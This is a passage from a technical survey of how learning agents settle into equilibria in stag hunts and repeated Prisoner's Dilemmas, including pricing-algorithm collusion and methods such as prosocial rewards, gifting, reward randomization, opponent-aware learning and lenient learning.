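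They then let agents estimate the action values from finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The share of runs at Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose above 80%, about twice the noise-free level. In further tests it approached 100% for many settings, although an exploration rate of 0.3 kept cooperation low.

The noise-free percentage is the size of a basin, but the noisy one also reflects movement between equilibria during the run. The share of runs at All-Defect first rose and then fell, and since All-Defect is always an equilibrium, noise must have pushed agents out of it. Grim Trigger's share also rose and then fell, but agents would have left it even without noise, because by Barfuss and Meylahn's formulas it is not an equilibrium at the discount factor of 0.99 and exploration rate of 0.1 that they used.

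In the stag hunt, noise tended to push Q-learners away from the better equilibrium. In repeated play with memory, it can have the opposite effect because the gaps between action values are different. With the payoffs used above and very little exploration, an agent at All-Defect values defection 0.2 more than cooperation. At Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, an agent that defects gains 0.2 now but gets 0.2 instead of 0.8 in the next round, so it values cooperation 0.6γ − 0.2 more than defection. This gap is larger than the one at All-Defect if γ is above 2/3, and at γ = 0.95 it is 0.37. When the gap is larger, an unlucky run of rewards is less likely to reverse an agent's preference at Win-Stay, Lose-Shift than at All-Defect.

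*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* uses a comparison of this kind to predict whether defection will dominate when agents never stop exploring. Across simulations, the predictions had macro F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, on a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Like stochastic stability, this result applies only to very long runs.

The experiments of Martucci and colleagues and Barfuss and Meylahn therefore complement each other, but one cannot simply combine their numbers:

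| | Martucci and colleagues | Barfuss and Meylahn |
|---|---|---|
| What agents remember | Whether both cooperated | Both players' last actions |
| Equilibrium that competes with All-Defect | Grim Trigger | Mainly Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
| Sampling noise | None in the basin results | Added through finite batches |
| Share reaching that equilibrium | 25% with full updates, up to about 62% with small ones | 40–50% without noise, over 80% with it |

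Martucci and colleagues have not measured how noise from finite batches would change their basins.

### Pricing algorithms: when coordination harms others

Price competition between two sellers resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sellers profit from high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learners set prices in such a market. The algorithms could not communicate, but each remembered the last round's prices. Average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and prices typically returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds.

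The buyers are not players, so the equilibrium that is best for the learners can be worse overall. In this market the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Moving to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by 0.23 per round and lowers the share of potential customers who buy from either firm from 94% to 73%. By the usual measure of consumer surplus, buyers lose 0.39, more than the firms gain. A larger basin for the cooperative equilibrium is therefore a danger here. Martucci and colleagues point out that the size of an update, which engineers usually choose for stability, could raise or lower the chance of collusion.

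In theory, learning can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. The folk theorem states, roughly, that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that includes any outcome in which both players average the same payoff between 0.2 and 0.8. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that finite-memory equilibria can come as close as desired to any such payoffs. It also shows that if independent Q-learners start with values close enough to those of one of these equilibria and take small enough learning steps, they keep to its strategies forever with probability close to 1.

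This result extends the theorem of Giannou and colleagues to other learning rules and, like that theorem, is local. It applies to both competitive and collusive outcomes but does not establish how many starting points lead to each. Martucci and colleagues compute bounds for one small game, but no comparable result exists for a realistic market.

### Would it happen in time?

A large basin matters little to a firm if its algorithm takes a century to reach the equilibrium. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, learning took between 400,000 and several million rounds. With 15 possible prices, each algorithm has 225 possible remembered price pairs and 3,375 values to learn, and it updates only one value per round. Calvano and colleagues also report in an online appendix that the algorithms settle only once exploration has almost disappeared. If prices change every hour, a million rounds take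 114 years. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on deep learning, calculates that the average run would take more than three years even with 30 price changes an hour.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that such results are no cause for alarm. They analysed a version with only two prices and found that learning was slow and often failed to reach a collusive equilibrium. Many of the high prices it produced were not supported by such an equilibrium. They also showed that strategies without any real punishment can generate the same pattern of prices after a forced cut. The 2026 version of the paper concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With the simulated firms' discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 200 rounds counts for less than 0.004% of a firm's total objective.

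Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues maintain in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer method called soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it maximises average profit instead of discounted profit. In the same kind of market, it could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly pricing. In 36% of the cases tested, the rival's response made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the others, the gain from deviating was typically hundredths of a percent.

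At 30 price changes an hour, 50,000 rounds would take ten weeks. But Frick notes that a round must last long enough for customers to react and for the firm to observe its profit, which limits how far faster repricing can shorten the process. As suggestive evidence from real markets, Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms.

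Faster learning weakens the objection about time, at least for newer algorithms. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulated firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, coordination that itself suggests an explicit agreement. Faster learning does not answer this objection. Frick's simulated firms are also identical and use the same kind of algorithm, in a market with constant costs per unit, no random changes in demand and no new competitors.

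## Changing the rewards

New agents usually start on the Hare side of the boundary. A designer who wants them to reach Stag can keep the learning rule and change the rewards. Prosocial rewards lower the threshold probability. Gifts between agents can move the boundary without changing the threshold. Reward randomization trains agents in altered games, then returns them to the original game with a better starting point.

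### Caring about the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer replace an agent's reward with a weighted average, putting weight *α* on the partner's reward and 1 − *α* on its own. At *α* = 0 the agent is selfish, at 1/2 it cares about both rewards equally, and at 1 it cares only about its partner. In the running example, a prosocial agent learns from these payoffs:

| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
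|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 3*α* |
| **Hare** | 3(1 − *α*) | 2 |

If the partner plays Stag with probability *y*, the advantage of Stag is now 3*y* − 2 + 3*α*, so the threshold is

p* = (2 − 3*α*)/3

It falls from 2/3 for a selfish agent to 1/6 at *α* = 1/2 and reaches zero at *α* = 2/3.

The partner's reward, unlike the earlier bonus of 100, depends on what the agent does. If the agent chooses Stag instead of Hare, the partner's reward rises from 0 to 4 when the partner hunts the stag, and from 2 to 3 when the partner hunts hares, because it no longer has to share them. The prosocial agent takes both gains into account, which favours Stag.

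Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that Stag's basin grows with either agent's *α*, and that one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to make Stag the only stable outcome. Once an agent's *α* is above 2/3, it does better with Stag whatever its partner does, so it learns to hunt the stag. Its partner, though still selfish, then does better with Stag too, because it faces a reliable stag hunter. The theorem requires that a player who takes a hare earns at least as much when the partner hunts the stag as when the partner also takes a hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer extend it to symmetric games with more actions, if every pair of actions forms such a stag hunt.

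Weaker prosociality also helps. Under plain gradient ascent, the boundary is the line where the two agents' probabilities of Stag add up to the sum of their thresholds. This gives:

| *α* of the two agents | Their thresholds | Stag's share of the square | Reached from random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 22% | Hare |
| 0.25 and 0 | 0.42 and 0.67 | 42% | Hare |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.42 | 65% | Stag |
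| 0.5 and 0 | 0.17 and 0.67 | 65% | Stag |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.17 and 0.17 | 94% | Stag |
| 0.7 and 0 | below 0 and 0.67 | 100% | Stag |

As long as both thresholds are positive, a pair that starts by choosing at random reaches Stag if the two weights add up to more than 1/3, however they are split between the agents. With weights of 0.5 and 0, the prosocial agent at first moves towards Stag twice as fast as its partner moves towards Hare. Its probability of choosing Stag passes 2/3 while its partner still hunts the stag fairly often, and the partner then starts moving towards Stag too.

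A guarantee from every starting point asks for more. An agent with *α* above 2/3 values its partner's reward more than twice as much as its own. Even an agent that maximises the total reward, with *α* = 1/2, would take a hare if its partner always did, because two hares are worth 4 in total and a mismatch only 3. In general, with *b* for Hare against Stag, *c* for Stag alone and *d* for both Hare, the weight at which the threshold reaches zero is

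*α*\* = (*d* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*)

*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds a matching condition in a stag hunt where a lone hunter gets −0.6, its partner gets 0.9 and two defectors get nothing. With a weight of 0.2 on the partner's payoff and 1 on one's own, both equilibria are stable. Raising the partner's weight to 0.8 makes full defection unstable, because the partner's gain then counts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than the lone hunter's loss of 0.6.

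### What happened in training

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared only *α* = 0 with *α* = 0.5 in their experiments, because a weight above one half can lead an agent to reduce its own reward even when this lowers the total. In their payoff-table game, hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2 and taking a hare always gives 1, so *α*\* is 1 regardless of how much a lone hunter loses, and the guarantee would require a completely selfless agent. Setting *α* to 0.5 only halves the threshold.

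Making one agent prosocial still helped policy-gradient agents considerably, almost as much as making both prosocial. The thresholds suggest a larger gap between the two cases. If a lone hunter loses 2 points, for instance, plain gradient ascent from evenly spread starting points reaches Stag 12.5% of the time with no prosocial agent, 38% with one and 72% with two. The policy-gradient agents used a softmax policy and a different optimiser, so their results need not match these figures.

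In larger groups, one agent's influence depends on whom it meets. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted the stag. The outer agents play only against the central agent, so if it always hunts the stag, each of them does best by hunting too. When every agent played against every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect because it was only one of the four opponents each of the others faced.

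Prosociality worked poorly in a game where five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and earn a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus a penalty for their own. The players coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high. When another player is making less effort, one player's extra effort raises nobody's payoff, so caring about the others gives no reason to make it. In the running example, by contrast, a player who hunts stag alone leaves its partner better off.

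Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural networks in four games that require more skill. Tang and colleagues later adapted two of these for their Monster-Hunt and Escalation experiments. In a third game, Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. The fourth was a version of the video game Pong in which both players score by keeping a rally going. When one player drops the ball, the other loses more points the longer the rally has lasted. Prosocial rewards generally increased coordination, but the gains were smallest in the grid version of the stag hunt and in Harvest at very high risk.

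Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but did little in the grid stag hunt. In Harvest, agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too. In the grid stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it, even if the agent is prosocial. When both agents are prosocial, the other agent also has a reason to approach the stag, because joining its partner there spares the partner the penalty. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, even with moderate penalties.

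### Who makes selfish agents care?

Wang and colleagues object that this method assumes a supervisor who can force agents to be prosocial. The single-agent result partly answers this objection. A developer who controls one agent and cares only about what it earns may still want to train it on prosocial rewards, because in the running example it earns 4 instead of 2.

Prosocial rewards work only if the partner adapts. Against a partner that always takes a hare, a sufficiently prosocial agent hunts the stag alone and earns 0 throughout training. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent indefinitely. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that prosocial rewards can slow learning when an agent has little influence on others' rewards, since those rewards mostly add noise.

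Selfish agents could instead agree to exchange part of their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, study agreements in which each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. For two agents, keeping a share of 1 − *α* produces exactly the prosocial rewards above. They looked for the largest share that agents can keep while still learning to cooperate. They began with agents already trained to be selfish, so they were testing whether agents stay at the selfish equilibrium once sharing starts.

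In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain. Their total reward averaged 295 when each kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the agents could keep about 25%. At that level, each agent weighted any other agent's reward half as much as its own.

Agents that had learned the task alone had not settled into a selfish pattern with others. They also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than these shares, though more slowly. This suggests a range in which both outcomes are stable and the starting point affects which one the agents reach, as in a stag hunt. The shares do not apply to the running example, because Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which each act of cooperation raises the total reward, and a lone stag hunter lowers it from 4 to 3.

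### Gifts that disappear

Wang and colleagues wanted agents to stay selfish and decide for themselves whether to share. They built on Lupu and Precup's *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (2020), in which agents can give rewards to each other. In Wang and colleagues' version, each agent has four actions: Stag, Hare, Stag with a gift and Hare with a gift. A gift moves 10 points from the giver to the partner, so it does not change their combined reward.

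Selfish agents do not give gifts at any equilibrium of a one-shot game. Whatever its partner does, an agent gets 10 more reward by playing Stag without a gift than with one, and the same is true of Hare. Wang and colleagues prove that the game with gifts has the same pure equilibria as the original, so gifts can affect only which equilibrium the agents reach. In a sample training run that began with frequent gifts, the agents gradually stopped giving and ended at Stag.

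They trained deep Q-learners 1,024 times in each game, with and without gifts:

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, lone hunter loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag hunt, lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag hunt, lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players, lone hunter loses 6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, lone hunter loses 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds in a row, lone hunter loses 6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |
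| Assurance (the better outcome is also safer) | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 100% | 100% |
| Matching game with equal payoffs | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of runs that reached an equilibrium with the highest total reward. Gifts helped most where the penalty for hunting alone was largest. The small decline at the mildest penalty may be chance, since a difference that large would arise about 7% of the time if gifts had no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder.

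### Do gifts reduce risk?

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts lowering the receiver's risk and so encouraging it to hunt the stag. This cannot be right for a one-shot game, because the players choose at the same time and the receiver gets the gift whether it hunts the stag or takes a hare. Like the bonus of 100, the gift leaves the threshold unchanged.

A gift can still affect the agent that gives it. Under the softmax policy that Wang and colleagues use in their theoretical analysis, the gradient changes each action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its payoff minus the agent's average payoff, with the subtraction done first. Let *π*(Stag) and *π*(Hare) be the probabilities of the two actions without gifts, *q* the probability that the agent gives, and *γ* the size of the gift.

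Gifts received raise every action's payoff and the average equally, so they cancel. Gifts given lower the agent's average by *γq*, which makes both actions without gifts look better by that amount. The agent reinforces the more probable of the two more strongly, so the gap between their scores, Stag minus Hare, changes at an additional rate of

*γq*(*π*(Stag) − *π*(Hare))

This term is positive if Stag already leads and negative if Hare does. Gifts therefore strengthen whichever action is ahead. The effect on the two actions that include gifts is the opposite, so the total probability of Stag barely changes at first. But as the agents stop giving, the actions without gifts come to determine the outcome.

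Suppose two agents in the running example both start with a 0.6 probability of Stag, give 10 points half the time, and follow exact gradients with a step size of 0.1:

| Updates | Probability of Stag | Probability of giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.670 | 0.15 |

Without gifts, this pair would end at Hare. With gifts, it passes 2/3 at the eighth update and ends at Stag. Gifts don't help a pair that starts at 0.5, because neither action is more likely than the other, and that pair ends at Hare. So when both players start with the same probability of playing Stag and give gifts half the time, gifts lower the starting probability needed to reach Stag from 2/3 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, although the threshold probability is still 2/3.

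This fits Wang and colleagues' own calculation with exact gradients, in which gifts enlarged Stag's basin at all three penalties and larger gifts enlarged it more. The threshold is well above 1/2 in all three games, so moving it towards 1/2 enlarges Stag's basin.

Their trained agents were Q-learners, so the derivation does not apply to them directly, but most of their results show a similar pattern. With gifts, the success rate hardly depended on the penalty. It was about 1/5 with two players, 1/8 with three and 1/14 with four. If each agent is equally likely to favour either action at first, and the group reaches Stag only if everyone favours it, these rates should be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The results for Assurance fit less well. Gifts move its dividing line from 1/3 towards 1/2, which should make the better outcome rarer, but success rose.

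Exploration probably explains why agents without gifts did so much worse at the higher penalties. At the start of training, the Q-learners picked a random action 30% of the time, so even one that favoured Stag hunted it only 85% of the time. That is above the threshold of 3/4, but below 7/8 and 11/12. Gifts seem to have kept some pairs hunting Stag until exploration declined. Gifts would not do this for a Q-learner with a separate estimate for each action, because giving lowers only the estimates for actions with gifts. In a neural network, all the estimates share parameters, so the losses from giving may also lower the estimate for the action the agent tries less.

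One could test the two explanations by destroying the gifts instead of delivering them. The benefit should disappear if gifts work by reducing the receiver's risk, but most of it should remain if they work through their effect on the giver.

In the ten-round game, by contrast, each agent sees its partner's latest action and can reward a stag hunter in the next round, so a gift can change the receiver's comparison of Stag and Hare. So can the contracts Willis and colleagues mention, which make payments conditional on what the players do. If a hunter who takes a hare must pay *t* points to a partner who hunts the stag, the threshold in the running example becomes (2 − *t*)/3. A payment of 1.5 lowers it to 1/6, as *α* = 1/2 does for two prosocial agents, and neither hunter pays when both hunt the stag.

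In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent gives others a share of its reward, and the size of the share depends on the relationship it infers with the receiver. A receiver therefore gets more if it helps the giver earn more. If two agents give each other the same fixed share, their rewards are again those of prosocial agents, with *α* equal to that share.

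### Learning in a different game first

Reward randomization takes advantage of the fact that a strategy that is hard to learn under one set of rewards may be easy to learn under another. The algorithm of Tang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose a range of possible rewards and draw several sets from it.
2. Train a separate pair of agents with policy gradient on each set.
3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best one.
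4. If necessary, train that pair further on the original rewards.

The method looks for a pair of policies that is already in the better equilibrium's basin of attraction in the original game, without changing that basin's boundary. Yasir and colleagues did much the same when they removed the reward for plants at the start of training.

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 2 applies to any one-shot stag hunt. If each of *N* training runs draws its four payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1 and starts from uniformly random policies, the probability that at least one run finds Stag is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*. For ten runs, this lower bound is 99.4%. The bound doesn't depend on the original game's payoffs because the runs train only on the randomly drawn ones.

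The constant is slightly wrong. A random draw is equally likely to produce any of four kinds of game:

| Kind of game drawn | Chance | Pair learns Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Stag is always better | 1/4 | always |
| Hare is always better | 1/4 | never |
| Matching is better | 1/4 | half the time |
| Mismatching is better | 1/4 | never |

Each run therefore succeeds with probability 3/8. The proof does not account for games in which mismatching is better, where both agents can start by moving towards Stag and still end up choosing different actions. With the corrected constant, at least one of ten runs succeeds 99.1% of the time, so the theorem's practical conclusion still holds. Finding Stag takes fewer than three runs on average, while ordinary restarts need about 5,200 in the harshest game that Tang and colleagues considered. In that game, though, the agents must choose Stag more than 99% of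 the time before returning to the original rewards, or they may return to Hare.

In an experiment with ten rounds per episode, one draw of new rewards helped the agents and another hurt them. The original game was the stag hunt, of the four used to test PPO, that gives a payoff of −50 for hunting alone. Agents trained on it settled on Hare and together earned 20 points per episode. Agents trained with a reward only for hunting together earned about 75 of a possible 80 points in the original game, without further training. Agents trained with a reward only for mismatches learned to mismatch and lost 470 points in the original game.

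In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues varied the rewards for catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. Their full method found the best joint hunt in every run, in which the two agents meet first and then approach the monster together. Agents trained on a fully shared reward earned less. In Escalation, removing the penalty for a broken streak was enough to produce the best policy. Tang and colleagues used three random seeds for each experiment.

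Tang and colleagues also tested the method in a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can trap computer-controlled cells more easily if they stay close together, but the larger agent can then eat the smaller one. Agents lose points when they lose mass under the standard rules, but not under the aggressive rules. They varied the reward for eating the other agent and how much each agent cared about the other's reward.

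| Training method | Reward, standard rules | Reward, aggressive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the original rewards | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of several such runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best pair from altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same pair after further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Under the standard rules, repeated runs on the original rewards did as well as altered rewards until the final round of training. The advantage of altering rewards is much clearer under the aggressive rules. Fully shared rewards led one agent to let the other eat it, because a gain for either counted for both, and the pair earned only 4.6. The best altered rewards kept both agents selfish and only removed the reward for eating each other. After further training on the original rewards, the agents hunted together and took turns giving up part of their mass.

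### Who chooses the final policy?

Reward randomization produces a collection of policies, and Tang and colleagues choose the best one with an evaluation function that the designer supplies, such as the sum of both agents' rewards. In their experiments, every equilibrium they found gave both agents equal rewards, so they used the first agent's reward. In a game like Bach or Stravinsky, the choice of function can determine which player gets their favourite concert. In a market, a function that counts only the sellers' profits will select high prices.

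The designer must also control both agents. If only one receives the selected policy and its partner has already settled on Hare, further training will teach the first agent to choose Hare too.

To handle partners outside the designer's control, Tang and colleagues trained an agent against a mixture of the policies they had found, so that it would learn to recognise and respond to its partner's strategy. In the ten-round stag hunt, the agent hunted the stag in 9.3 rounds with a partner that always did. With a partner that always took the hare, it still hunted the stag in 3.6 rounds on average, with wide variation between runs. Tang and colleagues count this as successful adaptation, but at the original penalty of 50 per failed hunt, the agent would lose about 180 points an episode.

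## Changing the way agents learn

Prosocial rewards and reward randomization both need a designer who can change the rewards, at least during training. A designer who cannot change them can still change how an agent learns from them. For example, the agent can anticipate how its partner will learn, give less weight to failed hunts, or value a gamble differently from a sure reward. In the running example, each of these changes can lead a pair that starts out choosing at random to settle on Stag instead of Hare. They can also leave an agent hunting stag alone if its partner never adapts.

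### Anticipating the partner's next update

In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent considers how its own policy will change its partner's next update. Methods that do this are called opponent-aware learning.

Suppose the first agent plays Stag with probability *x* and its partner with probability *y*. The partner's slope is 3*x* − 2, so after an update with step size *η* its probability will be *y* + *η*(3*x* − 2). If the first agent raises *x* slightly, the partner's next probability rises by 3*η* times as much. That helps the first agent, whose expected payoff rises with *y* at the rate 3*x* + 1. Multiplying the two effects gives an extra term, and the first agent now follows

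(3*y* − 2) + 3*η*(3*x* + 1)

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second is positive everywhere, so it always pushes towards Stag. When both agents play Stag half the time and *η* is 0.1, the ordinary slope is −0.5 and the second term is 0.75, so the agents move towards Stag.

A prosocial agent that puts weight *α* on its partner's reward has a slope of 3*y* − 2 + 3*α*. The opponent-aware agent therefore moves like a prosocial agent with *α* = *η*(3*x* + 1), which is 0.25 in this example. But it is still selfish, because it encourages its partner to hunt the stag only to increase its own expected reward.

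If both agents follow this rule in small steps, the boundary is a straight line, and the pair reaches Stag if *x* + *y* is greater than (4 − 6*η*)/(3 + 9*η*). Here *η* is the size of the update that each agent expects from the other. A designer can set *η* larger than the actual size.

| Anticipated step *η* | Pair reaches Stag if *x* + *y* exceeds | Stag's share of the square | Reached from random play |
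|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 22% | Hare |
| 0.02 | 1.22 | 30% | Hare |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 43% | Hare |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 62% | Stag |

Agents that start from random play learn to play Stag once *η* passes about 0.07. If only one agent is opponent-aware, it has to anticipate a step of about 0.12.

Opponent-aware agents also respond to rewards that depend only on the partner's action, which independent learners ignore. The earlier bonus of 100 whenever the partner plays Stag leaves the ordinary slope unchanged, but it raises 3*x* + 1 to 3*x* + 101, which adds 30 to the opponent-aware slope when *η* is 0.1. If the bonus came when the partner played Hare instead, the extra term would be negative and push both agents towards Hare, which would then be the better equilibrium.

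The extra term is nonzero only if one agent's behaviour changes what is best for the other. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the partner loses 0.2 by cooperating, whatever the first agent does, so the term is zero and both agents learn to defect. In repeated play the term can be nonzero, because agents can make their cooperation depend on each other's earlier moves.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) points out that LOLA requires access to the partner's policy parameters and learning rule, and that noisy estimates of the partner's response could make learning less stable. A wrong assumption about the partner can also lower the agent's payoff. Against a partner that always takes a hare and never learns, the agent's slope is −2 + 3*η*(3*x* + 1). If *η* is above 1/6, an agent that starts close enough to Stag keeps hunting the stag alone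 and earns nothing, because it wrongly expects the partner to respond.

### Which part of the update moves the boundary

Meta-MAPG, which Dong-Ki Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends this idea to several future updates and includes the agent's own future learning. Shcherbinin and colleagues split its update into three parts:

- the ordinary policy gradient
- an own-learning term, for how the agent's current policy affects its own later updates
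- a peer-learning term, for how it affects the other agents' later updates

In the running example, only the peer-learning term moves the mixed equilibrium, and the basin boundary with it. The own-learning term is zero because an agent's slope, 3*y* − 2, doesn't depend on its own probability *x*, so changing *x* now doesn't affect its own next update. With softmax scores, the own-learning term usually isn't zero, but it contains the ordinary slope as a factor, so it is still zero wherever Stag and Hare have the same expected payoff. For small steps, it can slightly change how fast an agent moves but not which action the agent moves towards. The peer-learning term is 9*η* at the mixed equilibrium, so a pair that would otherwise have stayed there moves to Stag.

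Shcherbinin and colleagues measure success by basin-entry probability, the chance that after a fixed number of updates the agents are in a region from which ordinary policy gradient is guaranteed to reach a chosen equilibrium. The designer chooses that equilibrium by a criterion such as payoff dominance. The criterion determines which runs count as successes but does not affect the updates.

On their grid of starting points, the full method raised Stag's share from 27.0% to 42.6%. They then ran four versions of the update 100 times each, with the same random seeds for every version, in the stag hunt and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

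| Update | Runs that reached Stag | Runs that reached cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference in the stag hunt, and the gap between 32% and 37% in the Prisoner's Dilemma could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs, even the 95% confidence intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly. The grid gives stronger evidence, because 72 of its 441 starting points switched from Hare to Stag and none switched the other way. The points that switched lay mostly along the old boundary, where a small push can change the outcome.

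Larger steps do not explain the gain. When Shcherbinin and colleagues enlarged the ordinary updates to match the average size of Meta-MAPG's early ones, Stag's share stayed at 27.2%. In another test, raising the weight on the correction from 0 to 5 increased the share from 29.8% to 62.8%.

They also prove that the correction can enlarge the region around a target equilibrium from which convergence is guaranteed. But the proof assumes that every slope is zero at the target and that learning corrects any small displacement from it. In the running example, the slopes at (Stag, Stag) are +1, and the agents stop there only because a probability can't exceed 1. With softmax scores, as in the experiment, the agents approach that equilibrium only as their scores grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the stag hunt, and the evidence for the method in this game comes from the experiments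 and from direct calculations like the one above.

A permanent correction could leave agents at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the peer-learning term may not be zero there. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore suggest switching it off once the agents have entered the target basin and continuing with ordinary policy gradient. In 80 runs of the stag hunt, 31.25% reached Stag without the correction, 41.25% with a permanent one and 42.5% when it was switched off partway. The last two figures differ by one run. A permanent correction does no harm here because it pushes the agents towards (Stag, Stag), where they would settle anyway once in its basin.

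The results with neural networks were much weaker. One test used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, where a counter separates the cooks so that neither can make soup alone. The average score over 25 runs was 3.10 with ordinary learning, 4.77 with the peer-learning term and 2.71 with both terms. But more than half the runs in every group scored zero, and a single run that scored 117 accounts for almost all of the 4.77. Four runs succeeded with ordinary learning, and none did when the correction was switched off halfway through training. The methods performed about equally in three other tasks, and in a neural-network version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all of them learned to defect.

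These tests used a rough approximation of the correction and limited its size, so a better version might still work. But they give little reason to expect the gains from the two-action game to carry over.

### Forgiving failed hunts

Another approach needs no model of the partner. Early in training, a hunt often fails because the partner is still exploring. An ordinary learner gives these failures full weight, so it undervalues hunting, which would earn a high reward with a partner that had learned to cooperate. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) presents an algorithm designed to overcome this problem, known as relative overgeneralization.

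A lenient learner ignores some of its low rewards. In a simple version, it collects *κ* rewards for an action and learns only from the highest. If the partner plays Stag with probability *y*, the chance that it does so in at least one of *κ* rounds is

*Y* = 1 − (1 − *y*)^*κ*

Stag then appears to be worth 4*Y* and Hare 2 + *Y*. These are the ordinary formulas with *Y* in place of *y*, so the agent learns as if its partner were more reliable than the partner really is. Stag looks better when *Y* exceeds 2/3, or equivalently when *y* exceeds 1 − (1/3)^(1/*κ*).

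Hysteretic learners, which Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, use two learning rates instead. They learn at the full rate from rewards that are better than expected, and at a fraction *h* of that rate from worse ones. On average, the estimates settle where the upward and downward corrections balance. This again gives 4*Y* for Stag and 2 + *Y* for Hare, but now

*Y* = *y* / (*y* + *h*(1 − *y*))

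and the threshold for *y* becomes 2*h*/(1 + 2*h*).

| Rewards per lenient update | Threshold | Hysteretic rate for bad news, relative to good | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1/5 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1/10 | 0.17 |

Learning from the better of two rewards is therefore enough to move a pair from random play to Stag. Even in the harshest game that Tang and colleagues considered, where ordinary policy gradient needs thousands of restarts, learning from the best of seven rewards is enough.

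Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, derived replicator equations for lenient versions of Q-learning and of cooperative coevolution, a method that evolves populations of strategies. In two standard coordination problems, leniency made learners more likely to reach the best outcome, and the degree of leniency mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Similarly, in the running example, the four learning rules compared earlier give Stag between 17% and 30% of the square, while learning from the better of two rewards raises Stag's share under the replicator dynamics from 26% to about 58%. *Learning in Networked Interactions* also reports that dynamics with leniency and mutation differ greatly from ordinary dynamics in stag hunts where agents play against their neighbours on a network.

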